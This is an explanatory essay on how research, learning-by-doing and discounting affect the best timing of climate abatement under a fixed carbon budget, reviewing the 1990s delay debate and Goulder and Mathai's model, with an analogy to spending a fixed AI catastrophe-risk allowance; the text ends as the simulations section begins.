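# Learning-by-doing and research in the timing of climate abatement, and what they imply for spending an AI risk allowance

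## Fixed allowances and the ways technology improves

Climate economists have argued since the 1990s over whether to cut greenhouse gas emissions early or wait if clean technology is expected to get cheaper. In an influential paper, *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, Goulder and Mathai (2000) found that the answer depends on what makes the technology cheaper. If spending on research lowers its cost, some emission cuts should move from the present to the future. If using the technology lowers its cost, cuts may move earlier or later, because the later savings depend on early use. A similar question arises for artificial intelligence (AI) once a developer or a society accepts a limited total risk of catastrophe and has to decide when to take that risk.

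### Carbon budgets and the cost of avoiding emissions

A carbon budget is a fixed total of emissions allowed over a period. It suits carbon dioxide because warming is roughly proportional to total emissions and depends little on their timing, as Seshadri (2018) explains in *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions*. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that from the start of 2026 the world could emit another 130 billion tonnes and keep an even chance of staying within 1.5°C of warming. That budget would last a little over three years at the 2025 rate of 42 billion tonnes a year, or about six if emissions fell in a straight line to zero. *Optimal Abatement Schedules for Excess Carbon Emissions Towards a Net-Zero Target* (2026) gives the general formula for a straight-line decline, in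 which a budget x with starting emissions c lasts 2x/c, twice as long as under constant emissions.

Abatement means emissions avoided relative to a baseline, which is what people would otherwise have emitted. If the baseline is 40 billion tonnes a year for 50 years, or 2,000 billion in all, a world with a budget of 1,000 billion must abate 1,000 billion tonnes. Once the budget and the baseline are fixed, total abatement is fixed too, and only its timing can vary.

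The dates matter because the marginal abatement cost, the cost of avoiding one more tonne, rises with the amount a country abates in a year, since people take the cheap options first. Seshadri uses a curve from DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, on which the first tonne costs nothing and the last, which brings emissions to zero, costs $550. With an exponent of 1.6, one of the values Seshadri plots, a country that has cut its emissions by half pays about $180 for the last tonne it avoids. Doing the same abatement in fewer years therefore costs more. If the curve doesn't change over time and the interest rate is zero, the cheapest plan abates the same amount every year.

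Interest rates are not usually zero, so future costs are discounted. At 3 percent, $100 put aside today grows to about $134 in ten years, so a bill of $134 due in ten years has a present value of about $100. *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2024) uses the standard formula for the discount rate, r = δ + ηg, where δ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent and η of 1.5, the rate is 4 percent.

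Now suppose that, at 3 percent interest, the last tonne avoided this year costs $100 and the last tonne avoided ten years from now will cost $168. The later tonne has a present value of about $125. Avoiding one more tonne now and one fewer then leaves total emissions unchanged and saves $25. Each swap of this kind raises the marginal cost now and lowers it later, and the swaps stop paying once the two are equal in present value. In symbols, with A(t) for abatement at time t and C(A) for its cost, the planner minimises

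∫ e^(−rt) C(A(t)) dt, subject to ∫ A(t) dt = A_total,

and the solution satisfies, at every date on which there is some abatement left to shift,

e^(−rt) C′(A(t)) = λ, or equally C′(A(t)) = λe^(rt).

The number λ is the shadow price of the budget, the present value of being allowed to emit one more tonne. The marginal cost of abatement rises at the rate of interest, a result economists call the Hotelling rule, after Harold Hotelling's 1931 work on exhaustible resources such as mines.

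If marginal costs are equal in present value, abatement rises over time. The marginal cost grows by 3 percent a year, and on Seshadri's curve with an exponent of 1.6, the share of emissions avoided then grows by about 1.9 percent a year. The cheapest plan therefore leaves more of the abatement for later even if technology never improves. Technical progress favours waiting only if it makes the cheapest plan delay abatement further than this.

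In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, calls the timing of emissions cuts a simple problem without technological change and a more complex one when climate policy itself affects technology (*Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions*). *Cost-effective carbon price pathways*, from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, shows how much such complications can matter. When the model includes learning, inertia in the energy system and a ban on net-negative emissions, the best carbon price starts two to three times as high as the Hotelling rule would set it for the same budget.

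All of this is cost-effectiveness analysis, which takes the emissions budget as given and looks for the cheapest way to stay within it. Cost-benefit analysis instead determines total emissions by weighing abatement costs against climate damage. A fixed risk allowance fits cost-effectiveness analysis.

### Use, research and time

Coppens and colleagues give an energy example for each of the main ways clean technology improves. Solar cells, they write, would still be expensive today without large-scale deployment. Nuclear fusion is at an early stage, where cost reductions depend mainly on research investment. Batteries for electric cars became cheaper partly through progress in another industry, where firms developed lithium-ion batteries for smartphones.

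Learning-by-doing is improvement that comes from carrying out an activity, which in the solar case is making and installing panels. R&D-driven technical change comes from spending on research, without using the technology at scale. Learning-by-waiting is improvement or information that arrives as time passes, even if the scale of use stays the same. People did work on those phone batteries, but climate policymakers only had to wait for the results. Economists call such progress exogenous because it comes from outside the policy being studied.

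Induced technical change is progress that policy brings about, through research or through use. Goulder, in *Induced Technological Change and Climate Policy*, separates policies that "push" technology, such as research funding, from policies that "pull" it into the market, such as a cap on emissions with tradable permits. A planner who relies on outside progress can only wait for it. Induced progress requires someone to act early, though that action may be research rather than deployment.

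Real technologies improve through a combination of these sources. Coppens and colleagues point out that a car battery, unlike a phone battery, needs a large capacity and high peak power, and that manufacturers will meet those needs sooner if they build electric cars in quantity. Battery prices have therefore fallen partly with time and partly through production, and the fall in price alone does not show how much each contributed.

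### The learning curve

The usual formula for learning-by-doing is a power law:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Cumulative output is everything produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls with each doubling.

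At a learning rate of 20 percent, 2^(−b) equals 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80. That is one doubling. The fourth unit costs $64 and the eighth about $51, and after ten doublings, at a little over a thousand units, the cost is down to about $11. (Measured rates differ between technologies; 20 percent is only a convenient figure.)

Under the formula, early units lower costs far more than late ones, because going from one unit to two saves the same percentage as going from a thousand to two thousand. A new industry can therefore double its experience with much less output than an old one. Seshadri notes that doublings become infrequent as abatement continues, so this kind of learning has less influence over time.

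In models of climate policy, cumulative abatement often takes the place of cumulative output. Coppens and colleagues write the marginal abatement cost as

MAC(t) = (cost without learning) × (S(t)/S(0))^(−χ),

where S is all the abatement done so far and χ plays the part of b: for each 1 percent added to S, the marginal cost falls by about χ percent. The stock S now has a value of its own. A tonne avoided today helps to keep within the budget and also makes every later tonne cheaper, and the value of that second effect is the shadow price of knowledge. The Hotelling rule in its simple form leaves it out.

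### Learning how dangerous something is

"Learning" can also mean finding out how much harm an activity does. A discovery about the climate can change the carbon budget itself, whereas cheaper solar panels lower the cost of staying within it.

The 1.5°C budget has lately shrunk in this way. Forster and colleagues put it 370 billion tonnes below the IPCC's figure for the start of 2020. The world emitted about 250 billion tonnes in between. Roughly another 100 billion were removed because scientists revised their models of aerosols, fine particles that cool the planet and mask some of the warming. Aerosol pollution should decline as countries clean up, and the new models imply that this will reveal more hidden warming. Smaller revisions account for the rest. The aerosol revision alone cut the allowance by more than two years' worth of emissions at the current rate, although nobody had emitted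 those tonnes and no technology had got worse.

Estimates made in the same year also differ. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects total carbon dioxide emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026. Subtracting that from 130 billion tonnes leaves about 87 billion for the start of 2027. The project's own estimate for that date is 150 billion, according to the Hungarian news report *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (Portfolio, 2026). The gap is about a year and a half of emissions.

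New information about danger can show that it is greater or smaller than expected, and the prospect of such information can favour caution before it arrives. The IPCC observed that when the target is uncertain, the probabilities of the various targets and an aversion to risk tend to favour a sharper early departure from current trends. A planner may thus have good reason to wait for cheaper technology and equally good reason not to wait for better information about the harm, so an argument about "learning" has to distinguish between the two.

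### A risk allowance

A risk allowance is the fixed total risk of catastrophe that a developer or society accepts over a period. Treating it like a carbon budget requires a measure of risk that adds up over time, as tonnes of carbon do. Hazards add up this way, while probabilities do so only approximately.

The hazard h(t) is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Over a short interval dt, the chance of getting through is 1 − h(t)dt. Multiplying these chances together over the whole period gives a survival probability of e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum (strictly, the integral) of h(t) over the period. So

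probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

When H is small, the result is close to H. Ten periods with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each give a total chance of 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent, which is close to the 10 percent from adding them. (One proposal for AI is a cap of 1 percent a month.) When the risks are larger, addition overstates the total by more, because a catastrophe can happen only once and later risks matter only if the world survives the earlier ones.

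| Chance in each period | Ten periods, simply added | Actual chance over ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 40.1% |
| 20% | 200% | 89.3% |

An allowance stated as a probability p converts to a cumulative hazard H = −ln(1 − p), so a society that accepts a 10 percent chance of catastrophe has an H of about 0.105 to spend. The order of spending doesn't change the total, so a 2 percent risk followed by an 8 percent risk gives the same overall chance of catastrophe as the reverse. Warming likewise depends little on when emissions occur, which is why the allowance can be compared to a carbon budget. The order of the risks still affects when a catastrophe would come, and so how many good years precede it.

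Most of the climate vocabulary carries over to AI risk. Abatement becomes the risk avoided, relative to the hazard developers would otherwise have run. The marginal abatement cost becomes the cost of avoiding one more unit of hazard, either as safety spending or as benefits forgone by holding a system back. Safety knowledge, the stock of methods and understanding that lowers the hazard of AI systems, takes the place of cheaper clean energy.

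Removing carbon dioxide can in principle reverse an overshoot of a carbon budget, but nothing comparable can restore an AI risk allowance. The United Nations Environment Programme now expects the world to overshoot 1.5°C. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the programme's estimate that coming back would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would be hard. Hazard is never negative, so a safe year stops H from growing but cannot reduce it. People who have come through a dangerous period unharmed may feel entitled to a fresh allowance, but taking one would mean the original allowance was not fixed.

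### Early abatement is late spending

Climate economists mostly discuss when to abate, while the question for a risk allowance is when to spend it. When the total is fixed, abating early means spending late. Suppose a country would emit 100 units in each of two periods without abatement, and its budget for both periods together is 100 units. If it abates 70 units in the first period, it emits 30 then and 70 in the second. Likewise, avoiding more AI risk early leaves more of the allowance for later. Front-loading here means spending more of an allowance early, whereas some climate economists use the term for doing more of the abatement early, which is the opposite.

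"Learning-by-doing" can refer to activities that use up the allowance or to activities that save it, so readers need to check which activity a claim about learning refers to. The solar industry learns by installing panels, which also avoids emissions. But people learn from burning fuel too. In one version of their model, Coppens and colleagues let the productivity of fossil energy grow with its use, just as clean energy improves with use. They expect further gains in fossil energy to be small only because the world has already used so much of it. An AI developer might likewise learn about safety by running a hazardous system and studying its failures, which spends the allowance, or by working with a restricted system, which spends much less of it.

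## The 1990s dispute over delaying emission cuts

The 1992 United Nations climate convention set the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases in the atmosphere but did not specify the level or the emission path to reach it. IPCC scientists then published emission paths leading to several possible levels. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, replied that other paths lead to the same levels and that those with later cuts are cheaper.

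Their central case was a ceiling of 550 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, about twice the level before industrialisation. On the IPCC path to 550 ppm, emissions stayed below 9 billion tonnes of carbon a year. On the path with later cuts, they rose for about 40 years, from just under 7 billion tonnes to about 11 billion, and then fell. (Economists in this dispute counted only the carbon. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so 7 billion tonnes of carbon is about 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the unit used above.) By 2100 the two paths differed by up to 0.2°C of warming and 4 centimetres of sea level, according to the IPCC's 2001 account of the paper.

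### Four reasons to cut later

Richels, Edmonds, Gruenspecht and Wigley set out most of the economics in a chapter of a workshop volume by Nakicenovic, Nordhaus and colleagues (1996), *Climate Change*. They began with the long life of existing equipment. People built today's power plants, houses and transport systems expecting to burn fossil fuel in them, and scrapping them early is expensive. If the cuts come later, owners can switch to cleaner equipment as the old wears out.

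Technical progress was another reason to delay cuts. Solar power, biomass and energy efficiency had already become much cheaper, and sustained research should make them cheaper still. It therefore made sense to use the carbon budget most heavily in the early years, when avoiding a tonne of emissions would cost the most.

Discounting also favors delay, even if technology does not improve. If removing a tonne of carbon costs $100 in both 1996 and 2020, $31 invested in 1996 at 5 percent a year would cover the cost in 2020.

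The last reason is that oceans and plants keep absorbing carbon dioxide. Carbon emitted early has more time to leave the air before the concentration must stabilise, so a path with later cuts can emit somewhat more in total. This advantage matters much less when the target is a carbon budget tied to warming rather than a ceiling on concentration.

To estimate the savings, Richels and colleagues used four models of the world economy. They started from a rule that rich countries return to their 1990 emissions by 2000 and go 20 percent below them by 2010. They then kept total emissions the same but let countries choose where and when to cut, which lowered the cost by more than 80 percent. Choosing where to cut lowered the cost by well over half on its own, so much of the saving did not come from delay. In all four models, the cheapest path moved some cuts later but did not postpone them all,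 because the emissions budget was too small.

In these models, technological progress depends only on the date. A solar panel in 2020 costs the same whether the world has spent the previous 25 years installing panels or has installed none, so a country that delays its cuts loses no progress. Richels and colleagues called for investment in research, but as something governments could pursue while emissions kept rising. They acknowledged critics' view that this assumption about progress made climate policy look too expensive, but replied that the direction of the error was unclear, since faster progress in energy might slow progress elsewhere in the economy.

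### Grubb's reply

Michael Grubb, then at the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, replied in the same volume and published the article in a journal in 1997. Grubb answered each of the reasons for delay with an opposing consideration.

On technology, he argued that companies do most of the useful development, in pursuit of markets. The cost of wind energy fell threefold in the 1980s, after California created an artificial market for it. Offshore oil platforms became much cheaper when falling oil prices forced companies to cut costs. If cutting emissions creates the market for clean technology, delaying the cuts also delays the cheaper technology that was the reason for waiting. Grubb, Chapuis and Ha-Duong had already made this argument in *The Economics of Changing Course* (1995), and concluded that steady early pressure becomes the best policy if emission limits induce progress.

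Markets can also lock a technology out. In the 1930s, engineers in Central Europe developed refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, but the technology declined once chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) took over, and it received little development for decades. Manufacturers revived it only when governments began to phase out CFCs.

Grubb accepted that scrapping equipment early is expensive, but pointed out that the world is always building more of it. On the 550 ppm path with later cuts, the world would build at least as much new carbon-burning capital over the next few decades as all existing energy systems contained, and would then have to replace the additional part with carbon-free sources. Making new equipment cleaner from the start avoids that. Discounting applies to climate damage as well as to the cost of cuts, and delay brings some of the damage forward. Grubb calculated that the warming influence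 of carbon dioxide would grow about 30 percent faster between 2000 and 2050 on the delayed path than on the IPCC's.

Grubb recommended cheap measures at once, cleaner new investment, and market incentives alongside government research. He did not want a crash programme, and he advised against deploying immature, costly technologies on a large scale. Wigley objected that the *Nature* paper was mainly scientific and contained no economic modelling. Grubb replied that its economic claims had attracted much political attention, and that the models behind them left out induced progress and most of the difficulty of changing course quickly.

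Neither side had much evidence on whether progress in clean energy slows progress elsewhere. Grubb thought there was little evidence that it does and asked for more research.

### Inertia and an unknown ceiling

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put numbers on part of this reply. Their model, called DIAM, finds the cheapest way to stay below a concentration ceiling. Apart from scaling factors, the cost of abatement in a given year is

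x² + D²A²,

where x is the share of emissions avoided, A is the change in that share since the year before, and D is the number of years the energy system characteristically takes to change. The first term is the cost of keeping emissions down and the second is the cost of changing course. With D at 50 years, raising the share by one percentage point in a year costs as much as holding emissions at half their baseline level for that year. Raising it by two points costs four times as much, so a sudden change is far more expensive than a gradual one.

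Existing models behaved roughly as if D were 20 years, a typical lifetime for power stations, cars and appliances. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 years was more realistic, because cities, roads and buildings last longer and new energy sources had taken about half a century to spread. They ran the model with both values and with discount rates of 3 and 5 percent.

They also ran cases in which the planner did not learn the ceiling until 2020. Before then, 450, 550 and 650 ppm were equally likely. The cuts below are reductions from baseline emissions, not counting any that pay for themselves.

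| Ceiling | Cheapest cut in 2020 | Added cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 450 ppm | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| Known to be 550 ppm | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, revealed in 2020 | 9–14% | not reported |

With a known ceiling of 550 ppm, these results are close to the case for delay, since the early cuts are small and waiting two decades costs little. Uncertainty about the ceiling adds 6 or 7 percentage points to the best cut in 2020, whichever values of D and the discount rate the planner uses. This is because cutting somewhat too much, if the ceiling turns out to be 650 ppm, costs less than waiting and then having to transform the whole energy system quickly if it turns out to be 450. If the planner learns the ceiling in 2035 instead, the best cut in 2020 rises to 21 percent in the one case reported, which has high inertia and the lower discount rate.

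Moving D from 20 to 50 years adds only 1 or 2 points by itself, but that figure depends on the cost formula. Ha-Duong and colleagues tried another formula, in which changing course costs extra only when it outpaces the natural replacement of equipment. With that formula, the longer D added 6 points when the ceiling was unknown. Inertia also makes the uncertainty matter, because a planner who could change course for free would wait until the ceiling was known.

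Hourcade (2010) later described the result as a drastic change, since delaying most of the cuts is justified if 550 ppm is known in advance, but significant early action is justified if it is only the average of the three possibilities. Ha-Duong, writing with Dumas (2004), recalled that the group had left the ceiling open because the recommended early cuts depended heavily on it and any particular ceiling was difficult to justify. In *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints* (1998), Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong gave each sector of the economy its own inertia and found that the best cuts then differ between sectors, especially if action starts 20 years late or planners underestimate the growth of transport.

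DIAM assumes that abatement gets 1 percent cheaper every year whatever anyone does, so it does not test Grubb's argument about technology. This assumption favours delay, as a higher discount rate would. The larger early cuts in the model result from inertia and the unknown ceiling, despite this assumption. Ha-Duong and colleagues expected learning to strengthen the case for early cuts, but Schwoon and Tol later combined learning with inertia and found a small, perhaps even negative effect.

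### Technologies that get cheaper only if someone builds them

Researchers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, did model learning from use. Their MESSAGE model calculates the cheapest mix of energy technologies over several decades, and Sabine Messner added learning curves for six kinds of power plant. *Technological Change and Diffusion as a Learning Process* (Nakicenovic 1997) describes the results. Solar panels started at $5,100 per kilowatt in 1990, and each doubling of installed capacity cut their cost by 28 percent. The cost could reach $1,000 by 2050, which would take about five doublings.

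Messner compared three versions of the model. In the first, costs stayed at their 1990 level. In the second, they fell on a fixed schedule, as in the models behind the case for delay. In the third, the learning version, they could fall just as far by 2050, but only if someone built the plants. The cheapest plan under the fixed schedule put off some investment until prices had come down, while the cheapest plan with learning called for building expensive plants early so that later ones would be cheap. Compared with the constant-cost version, total discounted investment was 6.6 percent lower with the fixed schedule and 9.7 percent lower with learning.

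Nakicenovic saw a contradiction in assuming that technology prices fall on a fixed schedule. One firm or country can wait for others to make a technology cheaper, but if the whole world waits, nobody builds the plants and the price does not fall. The planner in the learning version unrealistically knew every learning curve in advance, while a real investor has to buy early without knowing which technologies will improve. That version also left out any research that other industries lose.

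In *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures*, Grübler and Messner (1998) then combined MESSAGE with a model of the carbon cycle and returned to the 550 ppm ceiling. With constant technology costs and a discount rate of 7 percent, emissions up to 2030 were practically the same as those of Wigley, Richels and Edmonds. Learning lowered near-term emissions only slightly. At a 5 percent discount rate, adding learning had about the same effect on the early path as keeping costs constant and lowering the rate to 3 percent. Even with learning, emissions could rise to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon around 2030 and had to fall significantly only after 2050.

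The effect on later costs was much larger. With constant technology, the shadow price of the carbon limit rose from $10 a tonne of carbon in 2000 to about $1,200 near the end of the century, while with learning it levelled off at $500.

These runs compare learning with no progress at all, which is not quite the question in dispute, because Wigley, Richels and Edmonds expected progress too. They stressed the need for research, but in the models they relied on, technology improves whether or not anyone cuts emissions. Progress of that kind favours waiting, so comparing it with learning might well have shown a larger difference in early emissions. Messner's three versions include that comparison, but Nakicenovic mainly reports their results for investment and the mix of power plants, without a 550 ppm ceiling.

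### What the two sides disagreed about

Grübler and Messner confirmed the emission path of Wigley, Richels and Edmonds but rejected their advice. Both papers used the same ceiling and allowed emissions to rise for decades. But Grübler and Messner did not believe that cheap technology would arrive if the world carried on as usual. They wanted research, demonstration plants and small early markets to start at once, and said this need not mean large emission cuts in the short term.

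Ha-Duong and colleagues objected to treating the climate target as known. The disagreement about technology was over what makes it cheaper, and the critics grouped several causes together. Grubb's "induced" progress included both the experience firms gain by building wind turbines and the research they pay for because they expect to sell them. Both depend on policy, but only the first requires building many turbines early. A firm in the 1990s that expected strict limits in 2020 had a reason to do research right away, even if emissions had not yet begun to fall.

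The IPCC's Third Assessment Report (2001) did not settle the dispute. It noted that in every model the cheapest path delays some abatement when future cuts are cheaper, and that the amount delayed depends partly on how the modeller treats technology. It then cited papers by Grubb, Ha-Duong and their co-authors as showing that abatement can move towards the present "under appropriate circumstances". The report described these papers as studies of induced progress, learning-by-doing and inertia together, although Ha-Duong and colleagues had used a fixed rate of progress in 1997. It also acknowledged that economists had no adequate theory of how policy changes technology. To explain which circumstances affect the timing, the report drew on Goulder and Mathai, who had separated progress through research from progress through use.

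## Goulder and Mathai's model, 1998 to 2000

Lawrence Goulder, an economist at Stanford University, and Koshy Mathai built a model in which they could switch on either research or learning-by-doing and see how the cheapest plan changed. They circulated it as a working paper in 1998 and published the final version in 2000. Schwoon and Tol later added inertia to the model in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*. With inertia set to zero, their equations are the same as Goulder and Mathai's.

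### Knowledge as a stock

A single planner for the whole world decides how much to abate at each date. The cost is C(A, K), where A is abatement and K is knowledge, the accumulated understanding of how to cut emissions cheaply. Writing C_A for the marginal cost of abatement, and using further subscripts in the same way, the assumptions are

C_A > 0, C_AA > 0, C_K < 0, C_AK < 0.

Each further tonne of abatement costs more than the one before. Knowledge lowers both the total cost and the cost of the next tonne. If it lowered only the total cost, the planner would save money but have no reason to delay abatement.

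Knowledge grows in one of two ways:

research: dK/dt = αK + θG(I, K)

learning-by-doing: dK/dt = αK + θG(A, K)

The term αK is progress that occurs whatever the planner does. G is the knowledge added by research effort I in one version of the model and by abatement in the other, with diminishing returns in both. Each unit of research costs p(I), while learning costs nothing beyond the abatement that produces it.

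When θ is zero, the model includes only outside progress, and raising θ adds induced progress. Goulder and Mathai therefore compared a plan that counts on some outside progress with a plan that has the same outside progress and can also induce more.

The concentration of carbon dioxide, X, follows

dX/dt = E − A − uX,

where E is baseline emissions and u is the share that oceans and plants remove each year. The planner has one of two aims. Under cost-effectiveness, the planner minimises the discounted cost of abatement and research while keeping X below a ceiling from some date onwards. Under the benefit-cost aim there is no ceiling, and the planner minimises the same costs plus the damage that the carbon dioxide does.

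### Why research delays abatement

With a ceiling and research switched on, the cheapest plan meets four conditions:

1. C_A = τ
2. dτ/dt = (r + u)τ, until the ceiling takes effect
3. p(I) + p′(I)·I = μθG_I
4. dμ/dt = μ(r − α − θG_K) + C_K

Here τ is the shadow price of carbon, the cost to the planner of one more tonne in the air, and μ is the shadow price of knowledge. Under the first condition, the planner abates until the last tonne abated costs τ. In a market with no other failures, a carbon tax equal to τ would lead firms to do the same, so Goulder and Mathai call τ the optimal carbon tax.

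The second condition is the Hotelling rule with an added term for natural removal. Part of a tonne emitted early has left the air by the time the ceiling applies, so the tax starts lower than it would without removal and rises faster than the interest rate r. Setting u to zero gives the rule for a plain carbon budget.

The other two conditions govern research. The planner pays for research until the cost of the last unit equals the present value of what the resulting knowledge will save on later abatement.

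To find what induced progress does to the timing, raise θ slightly from zero and let Δ stand for the resulting change in each quantity, per unit of θ. Condition 1 must still hold afterwards, so C_AA·ΔA + C_AK·ΔK = Δτ, or

ΔA = (Δτ − C_AK·ΔK) / C_AA.

The denominator is positive, so it affects only the size of the change. Goulder and Mathai call the ΔK term in the numerator the knowledge-growth effect. Knowledge lowers the marginal cost of abatement, which raises abatement. The other term, Δτ, is the shadow-cost effect, which is zero or negative.

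The tax path falls because induced progress makes later abatement cheaper. A planner who emits an extra tonne today has to make up for it with more abatement before the ceiling applies, so the extra tonne costs less to offset.

Goulder and Mathai prove this by contradiction, roughly as follows. If the tax rose instead, it would be higher at every date before the ceiling applies, because it grows at the fixed rate r + u. The higher tax and greater knowledge would both raise abatement, so the planner would abate more at every date and finish below the ceiling. That plan pays for abatement the target does not require, so it cannot be the cheapest.

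At the starting date knowledge has not had time to grow. ΔK is zero, and only the shadow-cost effect is left:

ΔA₀ = Δτ₀ / C_AA ≤ 0.

Research can therefore lower initial abatement or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. Later, as knowledge accumulates, abatement must rise above the path it would have followed without research, because the planner still has to meet the same ceiling.

The planner delays abatement here but not climate policy. As the IPCC noted in summarizing the result, the carbon tax is lower with research but still has to start early. In a model of the United States economy that Goulder built with Stephen Schneider, a carbon tax of $25 a tonne imposed without warning costs $273 billion in lost output over a century. If the government announces the tax ten years ahead and lowers the rate to keep total emissions the same, the cost falls by about a third, to $181 billion.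 Firms that know the tax is coming start research at once and spread the work over more years.

### Why learning-by-doing can go either way

When knowledge comes from abatement, the first condition becomes

C_A = τ + μθG_A.

A tonne avoided now is worth τ for the carbon and a further μθG_A for the experience, so the planner accepts a marginal cost above the carbon tax. Raising θ from zero as before gives

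ΔA = (Δτ + μG_A − C_AK·ΔK) / C_AA,

and at the starting date

ΔA₀ = (Δτ₀ + μ₀G_A) / C_AA.

The new term, μG_A, which Goulder and Mathai call the learning-by-doing effect, is positive and favours early abatement. The shadow-cost effect still favours delay because, as under research, cheaper abatement later makes it easier to make up for a tonne emitted today. Theory alone does not determine which effect is larger, so learning-by-doing could raise or lower early abatement.

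When knowledge comes from research, abatement rises over time because both the tax and knowledge rise. This may not hold when knowledge comes from learning-by-doing, because the value of experience may shrink as fewer years remain in which to use it. Goulder writes that theory does not settle whether abatement should then rise or fall over time.

### Damages instead of a ceiling

Under the benefit-cost aim, the tax at any date is the present value of the damage that one more tonne will do:

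τ(t) = ∫ e^(−(r+u)(s−t)) D′(X(s)) ds, from t onwards,

where D′ is the marginal damage. The 1998 working paper by Goulder and Mathai announced a lower tax path without qualification. In the published version of 2000, Goulder and Mathai attached a condition for the benefit-cost case, that damage is convex, meaning that each further tonne does more harm than the one before. Induced progress then leads the planner to abate more. That lowers the concentration, and with it the harm from the next tonne, so the tax falls.

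If every tonne does the same harm whatever the concentration, D′ is constant, so the tax stays where it was and the shadow-cost effect disappears. With Δτ₀ = 0 in the formulas above, research leaves initial abatement unchanged and learning-by-doing always raises it. The claim that learning favours early action therefore holds in this special case, where no fixed total has to be met and the tax cannot fall.

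### A two-period example

A small example shows the two effects in numbers. It is this text's own, not Goulder and Mathai's. Baseline emissions are 10 units in each of two periods, and the budget for both together is 10, so total abatement must be 10. The planner minimises

½A₁² + δ·½g·A₂², with A₁ + A₂ = 10.

Here δ is a discount factor, the weight that a cost in the second period has today. With δ = 1 later costs count in full, and with δ = 0.25 they count for a quarter, as they would at 5 percent interest if the periods were about 28 years apart. The later cost relative to today's is g, which is 1 without progress. Research halves g and, for simplicity, is free. Under learning-by-doing, g = 1 − 0.05A₁, so each unit abated early lowers the cost of later abatement by 5 percent of its original level.

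Without learning, the cheapest plan equalises marginal costs in present value, so A₁ = δgA₂. With learning, an extra early unit also makes all the later abatement cheaper, and the condition becomes

A₁ = δgA₂ + δ·0.05·½A₂².

The first term on the right is the shadow price of the budget, which corresponds to the carbon tax. The second is the value of experience.

| Discount factor | Case | Early abatement | Late abatement | Shadow price | Value of experience |
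|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No progress | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.00 | – |
| 1 | Research | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.33 | – |
| 1 | Learning-by-doing | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.03 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | No progress | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.00 | – |
| 0.25 | Research | 1.1 | 8.9 | 1.11 | – |
| 0.25 | Learning-by-doing | 2.1 | 7.9 | 1.75 | 0.39 |

Research lowers early abatement at both discount factors. Learning lowers it when δ is 1, because the shadow price falls by 0.97 and experience adds back only 0.70. Learning raises it when δ is 0.25, because the shadow price falls by 0.25 and experience adds 0.39. Progress lowers the shadow price in every case, as the theorem implies.

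The reversal follows a simple rule. Start from the plan without learning and move a very small amount of abatement from the late period to the early one. Per unit moved, learning has two consequences:

- Late abatement is already cheaper, by 0.05A₁A₂ at the margin, so giving up a late unit saves less than it did.
- The additional experience takes 0.05·½A₂² off the cost of the remaining late abatement.

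Both amounts fall in the second period, so the discount factor affects them equally and drops out of the comparison. The move pays if ½A₂² is greater than A₁A₂, that is, if

A₂ > 2A₁.

Learning raises early abatement only if the plan without learning abates more than twice as much late as early. Total cost is convex in A₁, so if a small change in A₁ from that plan lowers total cost, the new cheapest plan lies in the same direction. The plan without learning has A₂/A₁ = 1/δ, so the condition is δ < ½. At 5 percent interest, the periods must be more than about 14 years apart, and at 3 percent, more than about 23.

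If nearly all the abatement comes late, learning-by-doing favors doing more early, because a little early experience makes a lot of later abatement cheaper and there is hardly any early abatement to postpone. If abatement is spread evenly, the planner already gains plenty of experience, and the lower later cost is a reason to postpone some of it.

The rule also does not depend on the speed of learning, 5 percent here. Faster learning makes the shift larger but does not change its direction. The factor of two arises because cost rises with the square of abatement. If cost rose with the cube, late abatement would have to be more than three times early abatement. Diminishing returns to experience raise the threshold further, because one more early unit then adds little to what has already been learned.

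### Learning compared with what?

Goulder and Mathai compare learning with no learning. People who say that learning-by-doing favours early action often have a different comparison in mind, between technology that gets cheaper through use and technology that gets cheaper by the same amount through the passage of time.

In the example with δ = 1, learning lowers the later cost to 0.76 of its original level. If the cost fell that far whatever the planner did, early abatement would be 4.3, compared with 4.7 when the fall depends on use. With δ = 0.25, the corresponding figures are 1.8 and 2.1. Early abatement is higher at any discount factor when the fall depends on use, because for a given g the learning condition only adds a positive term to A₁.

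The common summary is right in this example if it means that a planner should act earlier when costs fall only through use than when they would fall by the same amount anyway. It is wrong if it means that a planner should act earlier with learning than with no such cost reductions, because learning can then move abatement in either direction. The dispute of the 1990s was mostly about the first comparison.

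### The simulations

Goulder and Mathai then gave the model numbers. In their simulations the cost of abatement is proportional to

A³ / ((E − A)²·K).

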